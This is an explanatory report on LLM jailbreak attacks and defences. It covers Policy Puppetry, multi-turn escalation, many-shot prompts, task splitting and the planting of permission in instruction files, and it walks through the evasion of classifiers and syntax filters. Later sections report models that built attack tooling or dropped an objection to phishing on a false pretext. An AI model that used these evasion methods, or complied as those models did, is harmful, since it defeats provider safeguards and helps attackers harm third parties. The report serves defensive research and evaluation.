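*IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a newer set of training tasks, each graded by a short program so that the model's reward does not depend on another model's judgement. GPT-5 Mini resisted 63.8% of attempts by human testers who adapted their attacks, and training on these tasks raised that to 88.2%. The training also made the model more resistant to prompt injection. Neither result is specific to policy-file prompts, though the human testers may well have tried something similar.

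Critics doubt that models apply the ranking reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models did not follow it, and argues that a model can give too much weight internally to the user's request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* separates three kinds of failure: a model may miss an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly and still give the wrong answer. If Policy Puppetry works by looking official, it should cause ranking errors. If its structure weakens refusals instead, a model could rank everything correctly and still comply, and more training on ranking might not help. A reasoning model's written reasoning might show which of these happened.

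Many jailbreaks also don't contradict any written instruction. The healthcare chatbot had a rule in its system prompt, but the ban on weapons instructions usually comes from the model's training and may not appear in the context. Hierarchy training therefore also has to teach models that users cannot override safety training. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that users not be able to disable safety behaviour, suppress refusals, change the model's role or authorise restricted content.

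It also recommends training models to reason about conflicting instructions before they act. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason about safety policies before answering, and these models had low scores in Chen, Han and colleagues' experiment. That result is the closest thing to a test of such training against Policy Puppetry, but the study did not compare the same model with and without the training, so the scores could have another cause.

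### Separating instructions from data

If a model confuses data with instructions, a developer can try to mark the difference more clearly. Ye and colleagues describe several approaches. Some put repeated markers in the text to show where it came from. Others build the source into the numbers that represent each token, for example by adding a vector for its source:

*x* = *e*(token) + *s*(source)

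Here *e* represents the token itself, and *s* is the same for all text from one source. The word "French" would then be represented differently in a system prompt than in a user's message. This signal accompanies every token, unlike a tag at the beginning of a message.

The benefit may be smaller than it sounds. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* finds that these vectors mainly change how readily a model refuses, rather than how accurately it resolves conflicts. They can make a model look safer in attack tests while also making it refuse more legitimate instructions.

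Researchers designed most of these methods for prompt injection, where the model should never obey the attacker's text. Policy-file jailbreaks are harder to stop because they come from the user, whose instructions the model normally should follow. Even a perfect label would identify only the file's source, so the model would still have to know that users can choose French but cannot authorise spoilers. Separation therefore helps mainly when the model would otherwise mistake the file for the operator's text.

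*PICO* (2025) proposes a design that isolates trusted instructions from user text. It uses Policy Puppetry as a worked example, which explains how the design should respond to the attack but doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

### Removing the structure before judging

If structure weakens refusals, a safety check might work better on plain text. Pan and colleagues built a defence called SafeKeep on this idea. The agent's own model first receives the request with its tools described in plain text and decides whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If it judges the request safe, the agent proceeds with the original JSON, so the tools work as usual.

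Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%, and reduced the success of prompt injection from 25.6% to 2.5%. To find out whether the plain text mattered, the researchers also ran the same safety check with the tools still in JSON. These are the refusal rates for harmful requests:

| Model | No check | Check with JSON | Check with plain text |
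|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

Changing the format made a very large difference on the two small open models and a modest one on Gemini, while GPT-5.4 mini refused fewer harmful requests with plain text than with JSON. The effect of structure that Pan and colleagues measured inside small models may therefore be much weaker in commercial models, so it is a less certain explanation for Policy Puppetry's reported success on them.

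SafeKeep also appears to reduce the share of harmless tasks that agents handle correctly, from about 98% to 89%. The benchmark's overall accuracy figures imply this drop, given that it contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tried a similar idea on the user's message. They told a small model to copy out all the readable text from a prompt, judge each piece separately, and flag the prompt if any piece was harmful. This raised detection of their own attack from 50–70% to 87–100%, depending on the model. Without the copying step, the same procedure raised detection by only 2 to 11 percentage points. The models could evidently detect the harmful request but often missed it inside the code.

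That check wrongly flagged 3% to 12% of harmless prompts written to be ambiguous. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas did not test it on harmless prompts with large code structures, where they expect the most false alarms.

Neither experiment used policy-file prompts. SafeKeep rewrites the operator's tool descriptions. To have much effect on a policy file, it would have to rewrite the user's message too. Copying out the text seems easier to adapt, because a policy file has to contain the attacker's request in some form. But altered spelling could survive the copying, and a judge misled by the policy could still approve the request.

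### Looking for file syntax

A simpler defence is to block messages that look like configuration files. A filter can search for patterns such as angle brackets and matching tags, use a classifier that detects code, or compare the message with known attacks.

HiddenLayer's staff said in *policy puppetry* that filters like these catch the company's published examples but miss rewritten versions, because the attack does not need valid syntax. They also said a limit on message length would not help much, since their shortest policy was 200 characters. HiddenLayer sells a competing detector, which it says recognises the underlying intent, but the notes give no detection rates for either approach.

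Even so, the argument about syntax is sound if the attack works as HiddenLayer describes. A program that reads a settings file usually rejects it if a bracket is missing, but a language model can still interpret the broken file, and could probably interpret the same setting written as a bullet point or ordinary text. An attacker can therefore evade a filter that looks only for valid XML by writing the same settings without valid syntax.

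A filter with looser matching rules would flag many harmless messages, because programmers often paste files into chats. If 5% of messages contain a configuration file or something similar, and one message in 10,000 is a policy-file attack, a filter that caught everything resembling a file would flag about 500 harmless messages for every attack. It would also block the member who wanted replies in French.

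A syntax filter can still be useful as one signal among several, or in a product whose users never need to paste files. It would also stop people who copy a published prompt unchanged. HiddenLayer's staff predicted that providers could not practically fix the vulnerability, but Chen, Han and colleagues' results on gpt-oss suggest that a model can at least learn to resist the published version. To find out whether a defence works beyond the published version, researchers would need to test it on policies with the same meaning in valid syntax, broken syntax and plain prose, and on harmless files that it should allow.

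## Can separate classifiers stop all three attacks?

All three attacks change the text around a request, but a successful jailbreak still produces a reply with prohibited content. A second model can therefore check the reply without considering what led to it. If the book club's assistant writes that the heroine dies in the last chapter, a checker that has been given the ending can block the reply, whether the member used ten innocent questions, a hundred invented exchanges or a settings file. The checker doesn't have to rank instructions by source, as a model trained on an instruction hierarchy does, and its task doesn't include helping the user.

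The checker is itself a language model, though, so an attacker can try to fool both.

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions on a subject. They reason that a person without expertise would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere, so their chance of success is probably higher.

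### From written rules to two classifiers

The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, it lists harmful categories, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. The harmless list keeps the classifiers from blocking the whole subject.

A model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including multi-turn attacks and very long prompts. The developers add ordinary text from contractors to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, they can rewrite the rules and regenerate the data.

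Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. It also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code the output classifier couldn't read. The output classifier reads only the reply. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can read the reply as the model writes it, which TurnGate doesn't allow because it needs a finished draft.

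Training the output classifier minimises

λ × *L* + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not, *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, and BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. *L* measures how badly the classifier predicts the text itself, and λ sets how much that matters. As training goes on, *p*ₜ changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far:

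*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1. The highest estimate is the one that counts in use, because one alarm ends the reply.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They knew how the system worked, and most could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

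An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. The best reports mostly relied on rewording questions until they looked harmless or on getting very long answers that scored points through their length, so they exploited the scoring more than the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after an alarm.

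However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for any product. The test shows that very strict classifiers can withstand determined attackers, but it leaves open whether a usable classifier could.

For a practical version, Sharma and colleagues wrote new rules about chemical weapons and used a smaller model. They tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts built from techniques they had left out of the training data. The protected model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They also refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled real conversations, a rough estimate because it rests on only about 19 refusals. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

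### Judging the reply together with the conversation

Suppose a book-club member gets the assistant to call every death in the novel "a picnic". The assistant then writes that the heroine's picnic takes place in the last chapter, and a classifier that processes only the reply does not flag it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that disguised replies could get past the older output classifier, and that requests scattered through harmless material could get past the input classifier. The disguises also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. This difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

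Their solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes. Having both makes "picnic" easy to decode. A scattered request also tends to become recognisable once the model starts putting the pieces together. The researchers could reuse their input classifier for this without special training.

The trade-off is that the attacker's text is now part of the classifier's input, so a many-shot prompt or policy file could in principle influence its verdict on the reply.

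The exchange classifier also used about 50% more compute than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by running a check that needs little compute on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Their final version starts with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the internal activations that the protected model has already produced. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion operations.

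Training a probe to raise the alarm partway through a reply is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each token:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ/τ)

*z*ₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, the sum covers every position *s*, and τ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Training penalises the probe only slightly for giving a harmless opening a low score, even if the exchange turns harmful later, but heavily for giving a high score in a harmless exchange.

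If the probe's score passes a threshold, a full classifier also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On recorded attacks, a combination of this kind did better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

Human attackers tried every version. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

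| System | Relative cost | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The new design uses far less compute, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could be luck. The protected model and some of the questions and payments also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured the older design at 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that drop.

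The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak that made the version with two exchange classifiers answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The probe may miss harmful replies in Crescendo conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier, which was not trained on multi-turn attacks, tended to label such replies benign. If the probe also mislabelled them, it would not pass the exchange to the full classifier. However, Anthropic's training data does include multi-turn attacks.

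### Which of the three attacks did Anthropic test?

Gradual escalation has the best coverage. It was in the training data, and people who attacked the 2025 prototype used it.

Many-shot prompts probably come next. The training data included long attacks, and Sharma and colleagues drew on Anil and colleagues' study when they built their automated tests. They report that none of the successful human attacks used many-shot jailbreaking, though they don't say how many people tried it. Cunningham and colleagues cut the recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens when they analysed the probe. That fits about 59 examples of the length Anil and colleagues used, far fewer than the strongest many-shot prompts contain.

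Policy-file attacks have the least evidence. HiddenLayer announced Policy Puppetry about three months after the first classifier study. Some of the later bounty hunters may well have tried it, but the published discovery rates are not broken down by type of attack. A classifier that recognises the harmful reply should stop a policy-file attack as easily as any other, but this is an inference from the design.

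### Other guardrails and attackers who adapt

Independent tests of other classifiers are much less encouraging. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 versions of nine guardrails, which monitor a model without changing its weights. These are some of the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. LLM-Fuzzer sends single prompts and adapts them to the responses, ActorAttack as tested here uses multi-turn prompts prepared in advance, and X-Teaming adapts over several turns.

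| Guardrail | LLM-Fuzzer | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 22.7% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard, checking replies | 39.0% | 22.3% | 96.0% |
| WildGuard, checking replies | 9.0% | 14.8% | 95.0% |
| GuardReasoner, checking replies | 5.0% | 10.7% | 95.0% |
| GradientCuff | 36.0% | 11.8% | 64.0% |

Wang and colleagues class the three guardrails that check replies as session-level, meaning that they take the dialogue history into account, yet X-Teaming got past them almost every time. It can't have succeeded through adaptation alone, because WildGuard and GuardReasoner stopped most of LLM-Fuzzer's attacks, which also adapt. The guardrails seem to fail when an attack both adapts and is spread over several turns.

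GradientCuff, which looks for unusual patterns in how a model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes, did best against X-Teaming but failed on 64% of requests. It also flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions. Another guardrail wrongly flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless requests chosen because they look dangerous.

Wang and colleagues did not test Constitutional Classifiers, many-shot prompts or policy files. Anthropic's classifiers may do better because they focus on a few subjects and are trained on a wide range of attacks. The measures also differ, since X-Teaming counts each harmful request it gets answered as a success, while Anthropic's bounty is for one strategy that works on most of a set of requests. Only a test of both kinds of guardrail under the same attack would show which is stronger.

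*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that other comparisons also consistently find no defence that is best against everything, and that researchers have barely tested combinations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that many defences take a lot of compute to train or run. Anthropic's probe partly addresses both problems, since it needs little compute and works best in combination with another classifier.

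### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Even a very low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If a share π of requests are attacks, and a classifier flags a share *s* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless requests, then

share of alarms that are real = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

If a service gets 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 is an attack, it receives 100 attacks a day. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.05% of harmless requests would stop 95 attacks and interrupt about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 2% of its alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it would interrupt about 38,000 harmless requests, and only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

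At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the alarms fall at random. In practice, most fall on people whose work resembles the prohibited subject, such as chemists. A provider also can't sensibly ban users because of a single alarm.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

A false alarm does less damage if the user still gets an answer. Anthropic applied this idea in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and advanced AI development. When one of these classifiers was triggered, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, so a jailbreak that triggered a classifier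 could get only what Opus 4.8 could provide.

This allowed Anthropic to accept many more false alarms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that switches occurred in under 5% of sessions and that users received a notice each time. Five percent is a hundred times the earlier classifiers' 0.05% refusal rate, although the first figure counts sessions and the second counts requests.

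Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary should reach only this margin.

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to both models and restored it on July 1. It says the bypass stayed within the margin and that weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure covers only the reported technique, and an attacker would presumably try a different one.

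ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that neither a bounty programme lasting over 1,000 hours nor outside specialists found a universal jailbreak before the release. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* adds that Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI institute had made early progress towards one. The company considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant.

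A provider can make a classifier much less restrictive by rewriting its rules and retraining it. At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost every question about biology. In August, Anthropic described harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no rate.

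The Fable models now send biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and hacking requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so moving a policy file into an attachment should not hide it. If a user switches back to Fable in the same conversation, an earlier request can trigger the classifiers again.

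Routing also complicates research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Jailbreak researchers have to record which model wrote each reply, or they may attribute the older model's successes and failures to Fable 5.

### What a classifier leaves out

These classifiers block only content on the subjects their rules cover. In its description of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic says they do not cover most fraud, scams and cheating at games, and that it does not try to stop Claude revealing its system prompt. The classifiers would not protect the book club's secret endings or HiddenLayer's healthcare chatbot. An operator could write a constitution for its own rules, but would then have to generate training data, train the classifier and deal with false alarms.

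A classifier also works only if the text it checks contains something recognisably harmful. The crossword attacker asks for one clue per chat, so none of the chats does. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which could catch some of these attackers, but only once they have their answers.

A separate classifier works only while the provider controls the service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, or remove the code that acts on a probe's score. The developer can publish a guardrail alongside the model, as Meta does with Llama Guard, and a company acting in good faith may install it, but an attacker will leave it out and then have to overcome only the protections in the weights.

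## How well do current models withstand these attacks?

In laboratory tests published in 2026, multi-turn attacks had success rates from 8% to 88%, depending on the model, the attack and how the researchers counted. Covert tests of public chatbots and logs left by real attackers don't provide comparable rates, but they show how well complete products withstand people who have time and a specific goal.

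Nearly all of this evidence concerns multi-turn attacks, with much less on many-shot and policy-file attacks. GPT-5.4 resisted plain many-shot prompts but often failed when researchers presented the same content as a different kind of task. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly resisted the published Policy Puppetry template.

### Two attacks on six models

Wei, Lee and Erichson provide the cleanest comparison because they used the same requests, attacks and judge for every model. Their October 2026 study is mainly about how much of a conversation an attack needs, but it also reports how often ordinary attacks succeeded within five turns. An open model, Qwen2.5 32B, acted as the attacker for 159 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o scored the replies on a five-point scale, and only the top score counted as a success.

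| Target | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

The two oldest models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, did worst against both attacks. Size doesn't explain the difference. Muse Glimmer has about as many parameters as Qwen3 30B, but X-Teaming succeeded on it less than a quarter as often. Newer models aren't always resistant either. X-Teaming still got nearly half of the prohibited answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

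Comparisons between models depend heavily on the attack used. With ActorBreaker alone, Llama 3.3 would have looked only slightly weaker than Gemini 3.8 Flash. With 159 requests, small gaps also don't show which model is safer. For example, X-Teaming succeeded on 22 requests against GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 against Muse Glimmer.

An attacker could probably reach higher rates than these. The attacking model dates from 2024, and a more capable one might write better messages. The study also leaves out Anthropic's models, and the commercial models it tests are not their developers' strongest.

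### Cisco's test of 15 commercial models

The networking company Cisco ran a broader test but published less about its method. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. These are the success rates for eight of the models:

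| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A model that resists single prompts can still be vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn attacks succeeded nine times as often as single prompts against GPT-5.4, and four times as often against Gemini 3 Pro. Against each of the five Claude models, single prompts succeeded less than 4% of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded between 11% and 16% of the time.

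Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The two kinds of attack used different techniques, so the gap between the two columns can't be attributed to the extra turns alone. The results still support Conley and Chang's recommendation that developers test both ways, because the two tests rank the models differently.

The most useful comparison is between the two versions of Grok, which are the same model with reasoning on or off. Reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. That is a much clearer benefit than Zaremba and colleagues found for harmful requests in many-shot prompts, but it comes from one model. Customers who turn reasoning off to save time or money may unknowingly give up a good deal of protection.

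Conley and Chang also divided the attacks into five strategies. Averaged over all the models, Crescendo had the lowest success rate, at 20.0%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.9%. Developers have known about Crescendo since 2024 and may have trained against it, or Cisco's version may have been weak. Success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

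Some of the smaller differences between models are probably due to chance. Six of the 15 models had multi-turn rates between 11% and 14%, each with a margin of error of roughly three points, based on about 466 attacks per model. The gap between GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini (12.2%), is too large to dismiss as chance, so a developer's flagship model is not always its most resistant.

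### What Cisco counted as a success

Cisco's researchers chose many of the prompts because they were known to work well, so the rates, including the 88%, come from a deliberately hard test and don't measure the danger of ordinary use.

The successful attacks also vary greatly in seriousness. Across all the models, multi-turn attacks about murder succeeded in 46 of 75 cases, attempts to extract a hidden prompt in 31 of 75, and bomb threats in 2 of 54. Some of the single-turn prompts only asked for profanity. A model could therefore have a high overall attack success rate while refusing most of the most serious requests, or a low rate while complying with a few of them.

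Conley and Chang took each verdict from labels that Cisco's own testing process had already produced. They did not recheck the labels or describe how much of the labelling was done by people and how much by software. It is also not obvious what counts as one attack. The test contained 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. The success rate is a share of the attacks, so the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once could be much higher.

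Cisco tested the models through APIs, without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. All of the models predate Claude Fable 5 and its classifiers.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells a security product, AI Defense, which the findings are meant to inform, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SiliconANGLE also quotes the researchers' view that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", which is where such products operate. The results should therefore be repeated independently, though Cisco also published low rates for several models, which do little to help its sales.

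Later news coverage made the 88% sound more alarming than it was. In July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put the figure in a headline about biological weapons, but it is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning across Cisco's general categories of harm. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the same article describes Cisco researchers getting past the restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. This shows that gradual escalation can work on those products, but the 88% does not measure how often it does.

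Cisco tested open-weight models in the same way in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives multi-turn attack success rates from 25.86% for Google's model to 92.78% for Mistral's. For the closed models in the 2026 test, the lowest rate was lower but the highest was almost as high, so closed models are not necessarily resistant.

### Covert tests of public chatbots

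The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested finished products in spring 2026. Its investigators posed as ordinary subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. Two of the tests concerned a bomb and the other two an attack on the electricity grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, all four products provided information that a malicious person could use.

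Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards in under 12 hours per platform, using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but GAO concluded that the chatbots had assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

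According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, the investigators began with prompts prepared from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer. The successful attacks were therefore adaptive and multi-turn, like Crescendo.

It is less certain that GAO's investigators used gradual escalation, because GAO did not publish its techniques. An investigator who improvises could equally well invent a cover story, reword a refused request or split it into parts. The tests support the general finding that attackers who respond to a model's replies are more effective than prepared prompts, but they can't show that harmless early questions made the difference.

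How well a model appears to withstand these attacks can depend on whether single replies or whole conversations are judged. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and judged that three of them, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. Yet ChatGPT failed its only test when the whole conversation was judged. The three replies may have contained all the useful information, or it may have been spread over many replies that were acceptable individually. A monitor that blocked bad replies would help only in the first case.

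GAO's investigators succeeded in all four tests, but each platform faced only one scenario and the investigators had up to 24 working hours to succeed, so the results do not establish a 100% success rate. GAO did not identify the platforms in its results, so the results cannot be used to rank them, and the companies have changed their products since.

In another covert test, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as two teenagers on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. This time the questions became more serious as the conversation went on, moving from ones that suggested mental distress to ones about locations and weapons. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of the ten gave practical help over hundreds of tests.

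The order of the questions resembles gradual escalation, but it may have worked against the testers, because signs of distress should make a careful chatbot more cautious about a later question on weapons. Some of the chatbots might have answered the final question without the earlier ones, in which case the result is evidence of weak refusals more than of a successful jailbreak.

### What attackers' own logs show

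People who use AI to cause harm rarely document their methods, but some leave records by accident. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor store logs of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected logs and other files that attackers had left exposed and analysed them in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). Most of the activity involved closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

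The attackers seldom needed elaborate methods. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, and one of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the equipment under attack. Other attackers said they were taking part in a security competition or that a company had invited them to look for flaws.

Some attackers split a task across several sessions and files so that no single request revealed its purpose. The crossword example described this method, and the logs are good evidence that people use it outside the laboratory. An attack toolkit called Hephaestus automated the method. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the toolkit's operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective.

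The logs also contain something close to a policy-file attack. Some attackers wrote blanket permission into the memory or instruction files that a coding assistant reads at the start of each session. In one case that Mascellino describes, a fraudster told the model to treat every target as approved in advance. Talos reports that some of these attempts succeeded. They differ from Policy Puppetry because a coding assistant is supposed to follow its user's instruction files, so the attacker only had to put false statements in a real file rather than make a message look like a trusted document.

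A refusal can come too late. In one case, a user with little programming knowledge asked for software that floods a computer with traffic, supposedly to test the protection of a home network, and the model built it. As later messages made the real purpose clearer, the model objected more and more firmly, but the user already had the basic tool and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. TurnGate is meant to address this kind of failure by identifying the first reply that completes the harm.

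In another case, a model described a bulk email scheme as close to phishing, but withdrew its objection solely because the user made an unverified claim that the recipients were former customers. It also supplied an innocent explanation for some suspicious file names. Escalation played little part in this failure, since the model had recognised the problem and then accepted a false reason to ignore it.

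Many of these requests are hard to class as jailbreaks. Testing a network is legitimate if the user owns it, but the model can't check that. Better refusal training can't supply this information, although a provider could ask for proof of identity or limit some kinds of work to approved customers.

Talos gives no success rates, and its sample is not representative. It covers people who carelessly exposed their files, and those who gave up after an early refusal probably left little to find. More skilled attackers may use other methods and hide them better. The logs are therefore strong evidence that simple methods often work, though they are a poor guide to how common each method is. When a model refused one user's request, the user switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

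### Why the numbers cannot be ranked together

The four main sources differ in almost everything that affects a success rate:

| Source | What the attacker faced | Opportunity to retry | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Lee and Erichson | Six models | Five turns | Top score from GPT-4o |
| Conley and Chang | 15 models without a product's own filters | About 4.8 attacks per conversation | A label from Cisco's testing process |
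| GAO | Four public chatbots | Up to 24 working hours | Usable information, checked with experts |
| Talos | Coding assistants in real use | No set limit | No formal measure |

GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.8% comes from a different test with different requests, so it can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 24.7% or Claude Opus 4.5's 11.2% to judge which model is safer.

Even the same attack on the same model can give different results. Li and colleagues' agent-based version of X-Teaming succeeded on 70% of requests against Llama 3.3 70B in up to seven turns, while Wei, Lee and Erichson measured 80.5% in up to five turns. Fewer turns should have made the attack weaker, so the higher rate must come from differences in the requests, the judge or the attacking model.

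GAO's investigators checked whether the information would work in practice, which a judge model cannot do by reading a reply. A confident reply full of mistakes might get the top score from GPT-4o but fail GAO's check.

Safeguards outside the model matter too. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that companies monitor activity on their systems and ban accounts that break the rules. Anthropic discovered through such monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Star that bypassing one safeguard "doesn't bypass the others".

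A laboratory test that leaves out these measures may overstate the danger from a persistent attacker, who might be banned before making hundreds of attempts. But GAO's experience suggests that bans can come too late. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the GAO investigators' account only after their test was over.

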